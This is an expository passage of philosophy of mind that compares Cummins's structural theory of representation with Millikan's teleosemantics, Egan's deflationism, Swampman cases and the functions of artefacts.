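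Cummins emphasises that a modeller's intention doesn't make a model represent anything. A straight-line graph doesn't represent how far a falling body has travelled at each moment just because someone drew it for that purpose. Similarly, a programmer writing a program to play bridge might call a data structure "K-clubs" and intend it to represent the king of clubs. If the program fails completely, the structure doesn't represent that card. She might fix the program by correcting the instructions that use the structure, without changing the structure itself. So whether a symbol represents something depends on what the rest of the system does with it, and when a simulation goes wrong, the error may not lie in any particular symbol.

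S-representation comes in degrees because simulation does, and it is relative to a target. A model may fit one economy better than another, but Cummins thinks it is a misunderstanding to ask which economy the model "really" represents.

This gives him an unusual answer to the disjunction problem. Suppose a robot has an internal symbol that nearly always occurs with cats but occasionally with small foxes. Under one interpretation it tracks cats imperfectly, and under another it tracks "cats or small foxes" better. This was a problem for causal theories because the better fit seemed to remove the error. Cummins doesn't have to choose between the two statements, because on his view both are true. But he can say that the robot has made a mistake only relative to a particular interpretation.

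### The problem of cheap interpretations

Cummins thinks that not every one-to-one matching between a machine's states and other things counts as an interpretation. If every matching did, any adding machine would also be a multiplying machine, yet it took inventors a good deal of work to design calculators that multiply.

Suppose we try to read products off the display of an ordinary adding machine. When we enter 2 + 2, the display shows "4". Two times two is four, so "4" must mean four. When we enter 1 + 3, the display shows "4" again, but one times three is three, so now "4" must mean three. We can only keep this up by ignoring the display and working out each product ourselves from the keys we pressed, so the machine contributes nothing to the multiplication.

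One remedy is to require an interpretation to preserve structure, as an isomorphism does. This excludes ordinary multiplication, partly because zero times any number is zero and no number behaves like that in addition. But it doesn't exclude the function 2π(*x* + *y*). Someone could enter 2 + 3 and read the display "5" as 10π, or about 31.4. Reading the display this way would always give the right value of the function, although the machine has not multiplied anything by 2π.

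We can even interpret addition as multiplication if we choose the numbers carefully. If each numeral *n* stands for 2 to the power *n*, then "2" means 4, "3" means 8 and "5" means 32. Entering 2 + 3 displays "5", which is the correct answer to 4 × 8. This interpretation takes the display into account and gives "4" the same meaning every time, since 2 + 2 becomes 4 × 4, 1 + 3 becomes 2 × 8, and both equal 16. Slide rules work on the same principle, by adding lengths, and people accept that as multiplication.

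Cummins requires the interpretation to be *direct*, which means roughly that the calculation must happen in the system, not in the interpretation. He admits that he can't define directness. A ban on interpretations that involve calculation would be too weak, because someone could look up the answers in an enormous table. It would also be too strong, because it could rule out an adding machine that works in base 3. Such a machine shows "12" for five, and many of us would find the conversion as hard as the sum, but it is still an adding machine. Requiring the interpretation to take account of the display doesn't help either. We could still work out products from the keys and add the rule that "5" means there is no answer. We would then have to look at the display every time, but only to check that it didn't show "5".

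Cummins falls back on arguing that a nontrivial notion of interpretation must exist, because the usual explanation of how adding machines add is correct and relies on one. This is a reason to expect a solution, but not to expect one that is independent of human purposes. For example, whether the powers-of-two interpretation is direct may depend on whether someone has printed the right scale on the device.

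Another of Cummins's examples is a function that is the same as addition except that when two numbers add up to 5, the result is Richard Nixon, and adding a number to Nixon gives the same result as adding it to 5. An adding machine simulates this function perfectly if "5" represents Nixon. Cummins replies that "5" doesn't track Nixon through anything that happens to him, and that Nixon is involved only because someone invented a function that includes him. But he is embarrassed to have no general account of which functions are unfit for simulation.

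Ruling out such functions would still leave many interpretations. Logicians can give every mathematical expression a code number, for example, so a machine that adds also simulates some function that takes the code number of a sum to the code number of its answer. Cummins accepts that representation in his sense is easy to come by. He thinks this does no harm, because other interpretations of the machine don't weaken the explanation of how it adds. He seems right, but the extra interpretations would be a serious problem for a theory of ordinary thought, since someone thinking about the number five isn't usually thinking about its code number too.

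### Whether selection can choose

Asking how a system uses its states might reduce the number of interpretations. The eggs that go into a recipe and the hollandaise sauce that comes out could be symbols, but they aren't, because nobody uses them to stand for anything. Perhaps "5" represents five because something uses it that way, which is close to what Millikan says about the consumers of a signal.

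Cummins doesn't think a program's use of its own results singles out one interpretation. When one part of a program uses another part's result as input, the two form a larger computation, and an interpretation has to make sense of all of it. Such an interpretation is harder to find, but mathematical logic guarantees that if there is one, there are others.

He makes a similar argument about evolution. Suppose we can interpret the internal processes of a rubbish-collecting robot either as simulating its surroundings or as calculating a purely numerical function with the same structure. Selection could favour robots that collect rubbish well, but it acts only on their physical structure, which fits both interpretations. A robot that represents its surroundings will therefore do no better than one that represents numbers, so selection can't favour either content.

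Millikan can agree that selection responds only to physical structure, because in her theory a state's content comes from what made past responses succeed. Selection doesn't have to distinguish between contents that the state already has. Bees that followed a dance succeeded because they found nectar and ate it, and a mapping from dances to numbers wouldn't explain that success. As Shea pointed out, this history picks out one mapping from the many possible ones. Similarly, the rubbish robot's ancestors needed rubbish to be where they reached for it.

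Cummins considers theories that treat a creature's surroundings as part of the system that has content. He says that the creature and its environment together will have many interpretations if the creature alone does. But Millikan is asking what caused earlier bees to survive, not interpreting the bees and the nectar as one large system, and her question has an answer whether or not anyone interprets anything. Her reply excludes Nixon and the code numbers, which played no causal role in survival. It doesn't settle the choice between "fly" and "food", because both flies and food are part of the causal history of frogs.

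### Roles and beliefs

Cummins recognises that his theory is equivalent to a functional-role theory, in which a state's content comes from its place among other states. In conceptual-role theories, which are more specific, content comes only from a state's role in cognitive processes such as inference. They imply that a state means "cat" if it follows from the premises and leads to the conclusions that one would expect of a thought about cats.

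A computer simulates a pattern of thought if and only if its states are related to one another as those thoughts are. When it does, we can interpret one of its states as representing cats.

Cummins still prefers his own theory because he thinks it explains why having a role should amount to having a meaning. Students often complain that conceptual-role theories are circular because they explain content in terms of inference, which already involves content. Philosophers usually answer that they can define all the states together by their causal relations, without mentioning content. Cummins accepts this answer but thinks the students are partly right, because the definition locates the state that means "cat" in a network without explaining why occupying that position gives it a meaning. On his theory, the state has its meaning because it belongs to a simulation in which its role is to track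 cats.

Cummins also objects that conceptual-role theories tie representation to reasoning. Calculators don't reason, so these theories suggest that a calculator represents numbers in a fundamentally different way from a person. Computational theorists want to explain thought using a kind of representation that we already understand from calculators, and they can't do that if people represent things in a fundamentally different way.

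The philosopher Stephen Stich challenged computational theorists to say why they mention meaning at all, since a computer's parts respond to the physical form of its symbols and not to their meaning. Cummins answers that meaning doesn't cause the machine's behavior. The circuits explain why the machine shows "5", but we need an interpretation to explain why showing "5" was a case of adding.

To explain thinking in the same way, theorists must first specify a function for the brain to instantiate, just as we could specify addition before anyone built a machine. Cummins suspects that this is the hardest part of the computational programme. A system can simulate mechanics because mechanics has laws. But there are no special laws of clothing, and someone who always knows what to wear may be relying on examples rather than rules. People may recognise faces and find their way home in the same way.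 In such cases there might be nothing definite to simulate, and his account of representation would not apply.

Cummins doesn't offer s-representation as an account of ordinary belief. Fodor had proposed that to believe something is to have a representation of it in one's "belief box", a store of representations available as premises for reasoning, and that the belief gets its content from the representation. In the first chapter of his book, Cummins treats this as a theory that might be wrong, not as part of what "representation" means, and adds that it is extremely doubtful for anyone who accepts the computational theory.

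One reason for doubt comes from a thought experiment of Hilary Putnam's. On a planet called Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but isn't H2O. Someone there who is otherwise exactly like a person on Earth has beliefs about that liquid and not about water, but the same computations go on in both their heads. They also have the same cognitive capacities, in the sense of abilities they could take with them into new surroundings. Computational theorists want to explain capacities of this kind, so the content that matters to their explanations can't be the ordinary content of beliefs. A calculator is a simpler case, since it represents numbers without having any beliefs.

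### Targets and unexploited content

Cummins (1996) wrote in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* that he was tired of the disjunction problem, so he would begin with an account of error and see what it implied about representation. In his example, a chess program near the end of a game looks ahead to the position that would follow a certain series of moves. For this it needs a representation of that position, but it produces a grid that represents a different position, a stalemate, and so it rejects the move it was evaluating.

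The position that the program needed to represent is the *target*, the position that the grid represents is the *content*, and the error is the mismatch between them. The two can differ because the target depends on the function of producing a grid at that stage of the program, regardless of what the grid shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who sees crumpled newspaper blowing down the street as a cat. The newspaper is the target, and the content is about a cat.

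This account requires functions that things can fail to perform, and Cummins's 1975 definition of function doesn't provide them. According to Millikan, he proposes to take them from a theory like hers. But he no longer mentions use or function in his account of content. In that account, a representation equally represents everything that shares its structure.

Millikan objects that structure alone doesn't determine whether the chess program has made an error. Two things have the same structure only relative to a choice of parts and relations and a rule for matching them. For any chess position, including the one the program needed, there is a rule under which the program's grid matches it. We take the grid to show the wrong position because we read its rows and columns in the usual way. The rest of the program processes them the same way, which is why it finds a stalemate. The example therefore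 seems to support Millikan's view that the consumer, here the rest of the program, determines which rule applies.

She also finds it odd that, on Cummins's account, a representation can be correct even if the system that has to use it cannot do so and breaks down as a result. The representation might, for instance, be upside down for that system.

Cummins considers it an advantage that content doesn't depend on use. In 2006 he and several colleagues argued in *Representation and unexploited content* that a representation can have content that the system containing it can't currently exploit. They say that cognitive science needs a theory of content that allows for this, and that teleosemantic theories can't. Suppose that an animal has an inner map, and that it and its ancestors have used such maps only to tell which places are next to which. Distances on the map are also proportional to the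 real distances between the places. If the animal later learns to use these distances to take short cuts, it seems natural to say that the information was on the map all along. On a theory like Millikan's, it is hard to see how the distances could have been part of the content before then.

Millikan could reply that the match was only a resource at first, and became content when the animal began to use it. This reply is consistent, though it makes the animal's learning look less like a discovery. Cummins's alternative has a worse problem, because the same inner map also shares its structure with countless things that would never be any use to the animal. If use can't exclude them from what the map represents, Cummins needs something else that can.

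### Egan's deflationary successor

Frances Egan keeps Cummins's picture of the adding machine but doesn't look for a special relation between a state of the brain and what it represents. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, distinguishes two kinds of content. One of her examples is a model of reaching by Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise, in which the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the object. With positions in centimetres to the right of the body and in front of it, a hand at (10, 20) and a cup at (40, 60) give

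(40, 60) − (10, 20) = (30, 40),

so the hand has to move 30 centimetres to the right and 40 forward. The inputs to this mechanism represent vectors, and its output represents the difference between them. Egan calls this *mathematical content*. A sailor who knows where his ship and a buried treasure lie in relation to his home port could set a course by the same subtraction. The mechanism's states also represent hands and cups, which is their *cognitive content*, but Egan thinks they do so only because we are using the mechanism to explain reaching.

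In her view, mathematical content belongs to the scientific theory of a mechanism. Cognitive content belongs to a "gloss", an informal description that connects the mathematics with the ability we wanted to explain. She imagines a mechanism that helps creatures see by responding to edges. On a planet where light behaves differently, a physically identical mechanism helps creatures see by responding to shadows. Theorists on each planet would describe the mechanism in the way that suited their explanations. On our planet, if it responds to a shadow in poor light, we say that it has mistaken a shadow for an edge. It is still computing the same function, and has failed only at the task we set out to explain.

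Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* summarises her 2025 book, which applies this view to everyday talk about thoughts and perceptions as well as to science. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, describes the position as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism. Responding to a reader's comment, Egan says that a theorist might interpret the frog's signal as "fly" when studying the frog's place in its habitat, "food" when studying its survival, and "small dark moving thing" when studying how it catches prey. The reader replies that calling something a prey-catching mechanism already interprets it. Egan agrees that scientists describe what they want to explain in such terms, but denies that their explanations must use them too.

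Egan could accept Millikan's whole account of why frogs survived and deny only that it gives the signal one correct content. She also argues that theories like Millikan's are hopeless for mathematical content, since numbers and vectors don't cause anything. Philosophers still disagree about whether cognitive content is merely a gloss. Heemskerk, in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, takes Egan's view to imply that attributing such content is a way for scientists to market their research, and defends the content's role in explanation.

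Other critics doubt that Egan can be a realist about computation while denying that content is equally real. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, say the two views fit together uneasily. Michael Kirchhoff argues in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* that she confuses a computational model with the system it describes. Egan answers that the model is true of the system if the system has the properties of the model.

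In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir shows how hard it can be to say which properties those are. He describes an electronic gate whose output voltage is low only when both its inputs are low. If high voltage stands for "true", the output is true whenever at least one input is, so the gate computes OR. If low voltage stands for "true", the output is true only when both inputs are, so the same gate computes AND.

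Now suppose the gate controls a robot arm with sensors on the left and right of its gripping surface. If the sensors produce a high voltage when pressed, a high output means there is pressure on at least one side, and we would explain the arm's movements by the OR function. If they produce a low voltage when pressed, a low output means there is pressure on both sides, and we would explain the movements by AND. Shagrir concludes that what the voltages represent helps determine which function the gate computes. But if what they represent is only a gloss, then which function the gate computes seems to be partly a gloss too, whereas Egan wants to treat computation as real.

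This example is less of a problem for Cummins, because he can say that the gate simulates both functions. Anyone who thinks it computes only one of them in each arm has to find the reason outside the gate. Shagrir appeals to what the voltages represent. He notes that Fresco, Artiga and Wolf appeal instead to a device's function and to facts about its environment, much as Millikan does to work out what a bee's dance means.

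## Chance duplicates and manufactured things

The two gates in Shagrir's example are physically identical and differ only in their surroundings. A harder case for Millikan's theory is a pair of things with the same structure and surroundings but different pasts.

### A double made by lightning

The philosopher Donald Davidson described the best-known case in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. Nobody can tell the replica, Swampman, from Davidson. It walks out of the swamp, seems to greet Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles.

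Davidson still thinks there is a difference. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. He makes the sound "house", but he didn't learn it in circumstances that would give it a meaning, and Davidson doesn't see how he could mean anything by it or have any thoughts. In a footnote, Davidson allows that a thing that came about by accident could eventually think, since Swampman only needs time to acquire a history of dealings with the things around him.

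Millikan had told a similar story in her 1984 book, in which randomly moving molecules come together to form your exact double, and the double has no beliefs, hopes or fears. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (1996) explains that Davidson was concerned with what Swampman had never learned, while she was more concerned with his lack of ancestors. She thinks a thought needs both kinds of history to refer to anything, because learning connects the thought with its object and evolution determines how learning does this.

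Millikan's verdict on the double follows from the two conditions in her definition of a proper function. The double's heart isn't a copy of earlier hearts, since it resembles them only by coincidence, and no device with a function produced it. So pumping isn't its proper function, even though it pumps as well as yours does. Likewise, the double's eyes aren't for finding its way about, and when it scratches an itch, the scratching has no purpose.

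If Swampman has no functions, his states have no content either, because Millikan's mapping rules come from past successes and his brain has had none. He also can't make mistakes. Millikan says that if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking is. She even denies that he is tall or short, because these words compare a creature with others of its biological group and he doesn't belong to any such group.

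### The comparison with fool's gold

Millikan admits that many people think the double's heart obviously has the same function as yours, as it would on any theory that bases functions on what a thing can do now. Her reply, which she calls brazen, is that the double's heart is like fool's gold, which people have mistaken for gold even though they knew perfectly well what "gold" meant. The double's heart would show enough marks of purpose to fool an expert, but it would have no purpose. Those marks are reliable in real life because nothing remotely as complex and as well suited to survival has ever existed without a history of selection.

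One weakness of the comparison is that a chemist can tell fool's gold from gold by testing a sample, but no test on the double's heart would distinguish it from yours. Someone who studies hearts or minds might then ask why the difference matters. Millikan accepts that anyone discussing these cases must show that the dispute isn't just about words.

Her answer depends on what allows scientists to generalise. She uses "real kind" for a group whose members are alike for a reason, so that studying a few is a good guide to the rest. Samples of gold are alike because they have the same inner structure. Human beings differ somewhat in inner structure, since almost every human gene comes in more than one version. They are alike mainly because they copy their genes from a common pool and because selection removes many harmful changes. Frogs are alike for the same reasons, so a student can learn about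 frogs by dissecting one.

Davidson and Swampman form a real kind, because their structures are identical. Davidson and you belong to another, the human species. But it doesn't follow that you and Swampman belong to a real kind together. In Millikan's example, humans generally have a salivation reflex, so Davidson probably has one, and Swampman, being exactly like Davidson, probably has one too. She accepts this inference but says it works only because it relies on Davidson. Nothing connects humans in general with swamp creatures in general. Chance could in principle assemble anything, from your double to an elephant or the Eiffel Tower, and the only science that covers all of these is the science of physical objects.

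Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, finds this reply incomplete. If Davidson and Swampman fell off a cliff, the same laws would predict both falls, regardless of the history of the human species. Everyone agrees that we would also predict Swampman's behaviour correctly if we treated him as having Davidson's beliefs. Millikan therefore has to explain why generalisations about content depend on the species when generalisations about falling don't.

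### Could his present abilities be enough?

Millikan also argues that nothing about Swampman's present could determine what his thoughts refer to. His actual responses to Davidson's wife are a poor guide to whether he is thinking of her, because he may mistake her sister Elise for her and never find out. His actual dealings also can't explain how he could think about molybdenum, since he may never encounter it.

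We would therefore have to consider how he *would* respond in other circumstances, and it is hard to say which ones count. If we include a situation in which Davidson's wife disguises herself to fool him, he won't recognise her. If we include one in which a friend's lookalike has moved to town from Australia, then whom he is thinking of depends on who happens to live in Australia. We would like to consider only normal circumstances, but Millikan's argument about Amos the mouse applies here too. She thinks we can tell which circumstances are normal only from history, and Swampman has no history.

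Millikan says that this puts the burden of proof on her opponents, which seems fair. Anyone who thinks Swampman refers to one particular woman should explain how. The argument is less of a problem for Cummins. In his 1989 theory, a state represents whatever an interpretation assigns to it, and he never claimed that only one interpretation was right.

### Real animals without the right history

Millikan, Neander and David Papineau have replied that Swampman is imaginary and that their theories are about real creatures. Papineau, like Millikan, relies on the comparison with water and H2O, but he grants that real cases would threaten his theory if they were frequent.

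Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that there have been many real cases. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a new inner state, which occurs when a certain thing is nearby and makes her behave in a way that helps her survive. She therefore leaves many offspring that inherit the state. On a selected-effects theory, the state has content in the offspring, because it helped their mother survive and so helps explain why they have it. It has no content in the mother, because it arose in her by chance, even though she and her offspring behave the same way. Every type of representation that evolved must have begun with some animal like her.

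Peters shows that the theory has odd consequences for real animals. Millikan can't avoid them by saying that one generation is too short for selection, because that would only move the boundary to a later pair of animals that also behave alike. But these consequences are easier to accept than the one about Swampman, because the first state of this kind would have been very simple, and it isn't obvious that we should credit it with content. As Peters notes, the reasoning applies to functions too, and it doesn't seem absurd to say that the first tube that happened to push blood along was not yet *for* doing so.

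Peters also reports a related worry from Graham Macdonald and Cummins's 1996 book. If the mother's state doesn't represent anything, representing can't have helped her, and it is hard to see how selection could have favoured representing. Millikan could answer that the mother benefited because her state occurred when the right thing was there. Selection favoured this match, and later states of the same type then had the function of matching. So representation could result from selection without having existed beforehand.

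### Nothing yet to succeed at

Shea agrees that the states of a simple swamp system have no content when the system first forms, but for a different reason. We use content to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails, and he thinks a new swamp system has no successes or failures to explain.

He imagines two systems that form by chance. One, Catcher, reliably catches moving objects. The other, Misser, reliably reaches a little to one side, so that objects bounce off the edge of its hand. Both do this from many starting positions and adjust if something disturbs the object's path. If reliably producing a result were enough for success, both would be succeeding. If another accident then changed Catcher's wiring so that it started to behave like Misser, we could say that it was now wrong about where objects are, or that it was right about them and had a new aim, and nothing in its structure would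 favour either description.

Shea therefore brings in history, but it can be very recent. In his account, a system has the *task function* of producing a result if it reliably does so in varied circumstances and something has stabilised this behaviour. Natural selection can stabilise it, and so can learning from feedback or the result's contribution to the creature's survival. If one swamp monkey reaches for grapes and eats them, while another always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them, neither is making a mistake at first. But the grapes soon help keep the first monkey alive and reward its way of reaching, so getting grapes becomes one of its task functions. If its aim then shifts to the right, it is making a mistake.

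*Meaning and Normativity* (2003), a dissertation from the University of Texas at Austin, uses similar reasoning. It accepts that Millikan's verdict on Swampman is counterintuitive but defends it as part of the best explanation of how states with content can be correct or incorrect.

Shea contrasts his view with standard teleosemantic theories, which he takes to imply that a creature with no ancestors would lack content even after a long life of learning. This may not all apply to Millikan. In *Naturalizing Intentionality*, she says that behaviours learned by trial and error can have proper functions, because the animal copies them from its own earlier behaviours. In *The Language-Thought Partnership*, she complains that people wrongly took her to hold that all proper functions come from the selection of genes. A swamp monkey that repeats a movement because it got a grape last time seems to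 be copying its own behaviour in this way, so its movement could have a proper function. But since Millikan also thinks that reference requires an evolutionary past, she may have to say that the monkey's movements acquire purposes while its thoughts still refer to nothing.

Shea applies his view only to simple systems. He allows that a swamp human might have thoughts with content from the first moment, either because its thinking is more sophisticated or because it is conscious.

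### What computational theories need

Cummins's objection, in the chapter *Adaptational Role* (1989), relies less on intuitions about strange cases. He asks what kind of content a computational theory of cognition needs. On such a theory, two systems that run the same program on the same data structures are cognitively equivalent, whatever they are made of and however they came about. If a machine copied a person molecule by molecule, the duplicate would run whatever program the original runs, so on the computational theory the two would have the same representations. On Millikan's theory, the two may have different representations because their histories differ. Cummins concludes that her notion of representation isn't the one computational theorists use.

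He also gives a more practical version of the argument. People acquire certain data structures by learning English. Computational theorists expect that if they put the same structures directly into a machine with the right design, it will know English without having learned it. "Without this assumption," he writes, "AI makes no sense at all." He thinks evolution is as dispensable as learning, and that the argument applies equally to neural-network theories and any others that describe a cognitive system without regard to its physical make-up.

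The remark about AI seems too strong. Millikan can agree that engineers would need the right structures to build a machine that does what an English speaker does. She only has to deny that the machine's states automatically have the same content as the speaker's. Egan's example of a mechanism that detects edges on one planet and shadows on another suggests that two systems can share a computation without sharing all their content. Cummins would answer that a capacity is cognitive only when we describe it in terms of content, just as the adding machine adds only under an interpretation. He would then need content that depends on structure alone, but he has already conceded that structure alone allows many interpretations.

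### Copying a person

Cummins thinks there is a good deal to be said for the suggestion, which he credits to Clayton Lewis, that a machine that copied people might also pass on their proper functions. The duplicate's heart has its structure because the original heart has that structure, and the original heart exists because earlier hearts pumped. Genetic copying is no more sensitive to the history of selection than the machine is, since both just reproduce existing physical structure, so if genes can pass on functions, it is hard to see why the machine couldn't.

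This fits Millikan's short definition, which requires a copy, or a copy of a copy, but doesn't specify how the copy must be made. The duplicate therefore has a stronger claim to having purposes than Swampman, who resembles Davidson only by coincidence. The same reasoning might apply to copies of a computer file, such as the weights of a neural network.

Cummins still thinks the suggestion doesn't make Millikan's theory suitable for computational purposes. Computationally equivalent systems don't have to share a history. One might have evolved, engineers might have built another without seeing the first, and a third might have formed by chance. A computational theorist has to treat all three alike, even though copying doesn't connect them.

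He considers two other ways to rescue the theory. One is to say that a duplicate is equivalent to the original simply because it duplicates something with the right history. But then the equivalence depends on molecular structure, and history matters only as the usual way of producing that structure. The other is to give a system the content it would have had if it had come about in some possible way. But many possible histories could lead to the same structure, and they would give it different contents. Millikan appealed to actual history precisely to choose between these.

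Cummins accepts that history matters to ordinary beliefs. In an example he takes from Stich, Cummins says, "I sold my car for a thousand dollars," and this is true. When his duplicate says the same thing, it is false, because the duplicate never owned the car. Their beliefs differ although their data structures are the same. Cummins takes this as a further reason to deny that beliefs get their content from data structures. He says his argument is not a criticism of Millikan, because she was trying to explain belief, not the representations of computational theory.

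So Millikan and Cummins could both be right about the duplicate. It might share the representations that explain how the original reasons, but not all the original's beliefs. They still disagree about what psychology studies. For Millikan, human psychology is about a species with a particular past, while Cummins is interested in a theory of capacities that a system could have whatever its past.

Cummins also objects to putting history first because we seldom know a signal's history of selection before we know what the signal means. Researchers found that bees' dances correlated with flowers, and then worked out why selection would have favoured the dances. If the bees had always found a pile of rocks, milled around and gone home, he thinks we could justifiably have said that the dance meant rocks, even though its evolution would have baffled us. Millikan can reply that a correlation is good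 evidence of content but doesn't constitute it. But if flying to the rocks had never done bees any good, she would have to say that the dance meant nothing, and some people will find Cummins's answer more natural.

### How tools get their purposes

Manufactured things don't have biological ancestors, but they don't come about by coincidence either. On Millikan's theory, a tool can get a proper function in two ways.

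One way a manufactured thing can get a purpose is by copying. People make screwdrivers to much the same pattern as earlier ones because the earlier ones turned screws. A new screwdriver therefore exists partly because the ones it was copied from turned screws. It meets the same condition as a heart does, even though no genes are involved.

The other way is through the maker's intention. Millikan holds that an intention's proper function is to bring about what the person intends. If someone makes a screwdriver to turn screws, the intention normally achieves its end by producing such a tool, and the tool derives its function from the intention. Most screwdrivers get the same function in both ways.

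A broken can opener is still for opening cans, both because its design comes from openers that worked and because its maker meant it to open cans. A prototype that has never worked gets its function only from its maker's intention. Millikan's example is the train brake that Christopher Robin made with a piece of string. He said, "It's a very good brake, but it hasn't worked yet." She thinks the joke is that he calls it very good, not that he calls it a brake. Since no earlier brake of this design had stopped a train, its function has to come from his intention. Such cases support Roloff's argument in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that no selected-effects theory can do without derived functions.

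The two routes can also lead to different functions. Suppose a workshop makes charms to keep ships from sinking, and sailors keep buying them because wearing one calms them. No charm has ever kept a ship afloat, so copying can't give the charms that function. It comes from the makers' intentions, though the charms never perform it. Copying gives them another function, calming sailors, which they perform well even if the makers never thought of it.

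### The sundial and the fallen stone

Cummins explains why a sundial has a gnomon, the upright piece that casts the shadow, by the designer's reason for putting it there. The gnomon is there because the designer believed it would cast a suitable shadow, not because of any shadow it actually cast. The explanation would be just as good if the designer had got the angle wrong and the dial had never told the right time.

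In a footnote, Cummins looks for a case where a thing's performance helps cause its presence. The nearest he can describe is a designer who notices something similar doing the job in a similar system, believes a new one would do it too, and so puts one in. This is very close to Millikan's copying route, so she and Cummins can agree on the whole chain of causes for many artefacts, though he emphasises the designer's belief and she also counts what led to it.

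Local people use the fallen stone as a sundial, though no designer's belief explains why it is there. Cummins still allows it a function, because regular use can give a thing one. If he always sharpens his knives on a certain stone, that is what the stone is for. A hollow in a rock may have the function of holding holy water even though a glacier made it.

The fallen stone has no proper function by Millikan's short definition, because it isn't a copy of earlier stones that told the time and nobody produced it intentionally. The custom of reading the time from it has a proper function if people learned it from one another and kept it up because it worked. The stone itself merely functions as a clock, in the sense that Millikan leaves to Cummins's account.

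This seems less satisfactory if people have looked after the stone. Suppose they cleared away the rest of the ruin but left this piece because they could tell the time by it. Its shadow would then help to explain why the stone is still there, though not how it arrived. This is a real explanation by past effects, but it falls outside Millikan's definition because nothing has been copied.

### Whether a maker's purpose is second-hand

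Ryder and colleagues read Cummins as holding that only artefacts have functions in the sense of purposes, since it is hard to see how a thing could be *supposed* to do something unless somebody made it to do that. On this reading, a maker's purpose is the standard case, and we attribute purposes to hearts only by a mistaken analogy. Millikan, by contrast, holds that makers can have purposes only because selection and learning gave purposes to the mechanisms in their heads.

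On Millikan's theory, many natural things take their functions from whatever produced them, as a screwdriver does. Examples include a chameleon's skin pattern and a human intention. If this made a screwdriver's purpose second-hand in a way that a heart's isn't, then the screwdriver maker's own purposes would be second-hand too.

The screwdriver still differs from the skin pattern, because a function that a tool gets from an intention depends on somebody's thoughts, as the trackpad's does. Shea therefore counts the results of deliberate design as task functions but leaves them out of his explanation of where content originally comes from.

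When a tool's function comes from copying, it depends less on what the tool's maker was thinking. Suppose an apprentice copies his master's carpentry plane, including a groove that neither of them understands. The groove keeps shavings from clogging the blade, and planes with the groove have outsold planes without it. The groove is then for clearing shavings, though nobody in the workshop ever had that purpose in mind. Buyers' preferences are part of the history, but the function doesn't depend on what anyone thought about the groove. Some philosophers want a single account of functions that come from evolution and functions that come from human intention. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, tries to provide one by adding to the historical theory a condition about contributing to goals.

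### When makers and users want different things

People often use things for purposes their makers never considered. The book *Doing Things with Things* distinguishes what a designer meant an object to do from what the object may occasionally be useful for. Designers meant spoons to stir and carry food, for example. Someone who opens a tin of paint with a screwdriver is using it for a purpose of her own, but this doesn't change what screwdrivers are for. A screwdriver whose tip is too worn to grip a screw is defective even if it opens tins well.

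Under Millikan's short definition, the user's intention gives a derived function to her action but no further function to the screwdriver, because the intention produces only the action. If we extended the definition to cover whatever people use as a means to their ends, the fallen stone would have a proper function too, and it would be harder to distinguish what a thing is for from what somebody happens to be doing with it.

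Use can change a tool's function if it affects what people make later. Suppose a company sells a putty for cleaning walls, and most of its customers buy it for their children to model with. If the company keeps making the putty because of those sales, later batches exist because earlier ones were good for modelling. This copying gives them modelling as a function, even if the managers still think of the putty as a cleaner and their intention gives it a second function. Millikan can accept both. But if a new batch is good for modelling and bad for cleaning, whether it is defective depends on which function we mean.

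Cummins can describe the same situation without treating it as a conflict. The managers' beliefs explain why the factory makes the putty, and the children's habits give it a function in the home. His account is simpler here, though it doesn't by itself determine whether the batch that cleans badly is a failure.

A conflict of purposes in a measuring instrument also affects what its readings represent. Suppose a dishonest grocer builds a scale that shows 1,000 grams when the pan holds 900, and overstates every other weight by the same proportion. He copies the rest of the design from ordinary scales, which people kept making because their readings matched the weights. His scale inherits from them the function of showing the true weight, which it fails to perform, but his intention also gives it the function of overcharging customers, which it performs perfectly.

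On Millikan's theory, the reading "1,000" is false, because relying on such readings helped earlier buyers and sellers when the pan held 1,000 grams. Cummins's 1989 theory also allows an interpretation under which "1,000" stands for 900 grams and the scale is accurate. The grocer could use the scale that way to check his own stock. Cummins can accept both interpretations, but to explain why the customers have a right to complain, he would have to look beyond the scale's structure to the practice of buying and selling by weight.

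## Whether purpose and meaning require experience

The grocer's scale has no experiences, yet its readings seem to be true or false. According to the phenomenal intentionality theory, they mean something only because the people who make and read scales have conscious thoughts about weight. In *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, Kriegel describes the dispute as being about how aboutness first appeared. Philosophers such as Millikan think it appeared with a certain relation between inner states and their surroundings, while their opponents think it appeared with a certain kind of experience. On either view, it could then spread to other things, such as traffic signs.

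*The Role of Valence in Intentionality* (Anderson, 2017) divides the standard version of the theory into two claims. The first is that if someone is consciously aware of a mental state's content, the state has that content without deriving it from anything else. The second is that if she isn't aware of the content and couldn't become aware of it, any content the state has is derived. Arguments for the first claim don't automatically support the second. Experience might be enough to make a state about something without being the only thing that can, in which case a bee's dance could be about flowers even if bees feel nothing.

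### What experience seems to present

Terence Horgan and John Tienson ask readers to imagine seeing a red pen on a table. The red looks like a property of the pen, and the pen seems to be at a certain place in a room. They conclude that we can't separate what the experience is like from what it presents.

Charles Siewert uses accuracy to argue for something similar. Suppose it looks to you as if there is something X-shaped in front of you. The way things look is accurate if there is such a thing and inaccurate if there isn't. A mark on paper needs someone to interpret it before it can be accurate or inaccurate, but your experience apparently doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Brie Gertler's reply that content might give rise to the experience instead of the other way round. Siewert's observation that experience and content go together fits both explanations.

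Two thought experiments are meant to separate experience from everything else. In the first, a computer feeds a duplicate of a woman's brain in a vat the same stimulation that her own brain receives. When she believes she is lying on a beach with an iced coffee, the brain in the vat seems to believe the same thing, falsely. In the second, Kriegel imagines a soul that has experiences just like ours in an otherwise empty world, and thinks it would share some of our mental contents.

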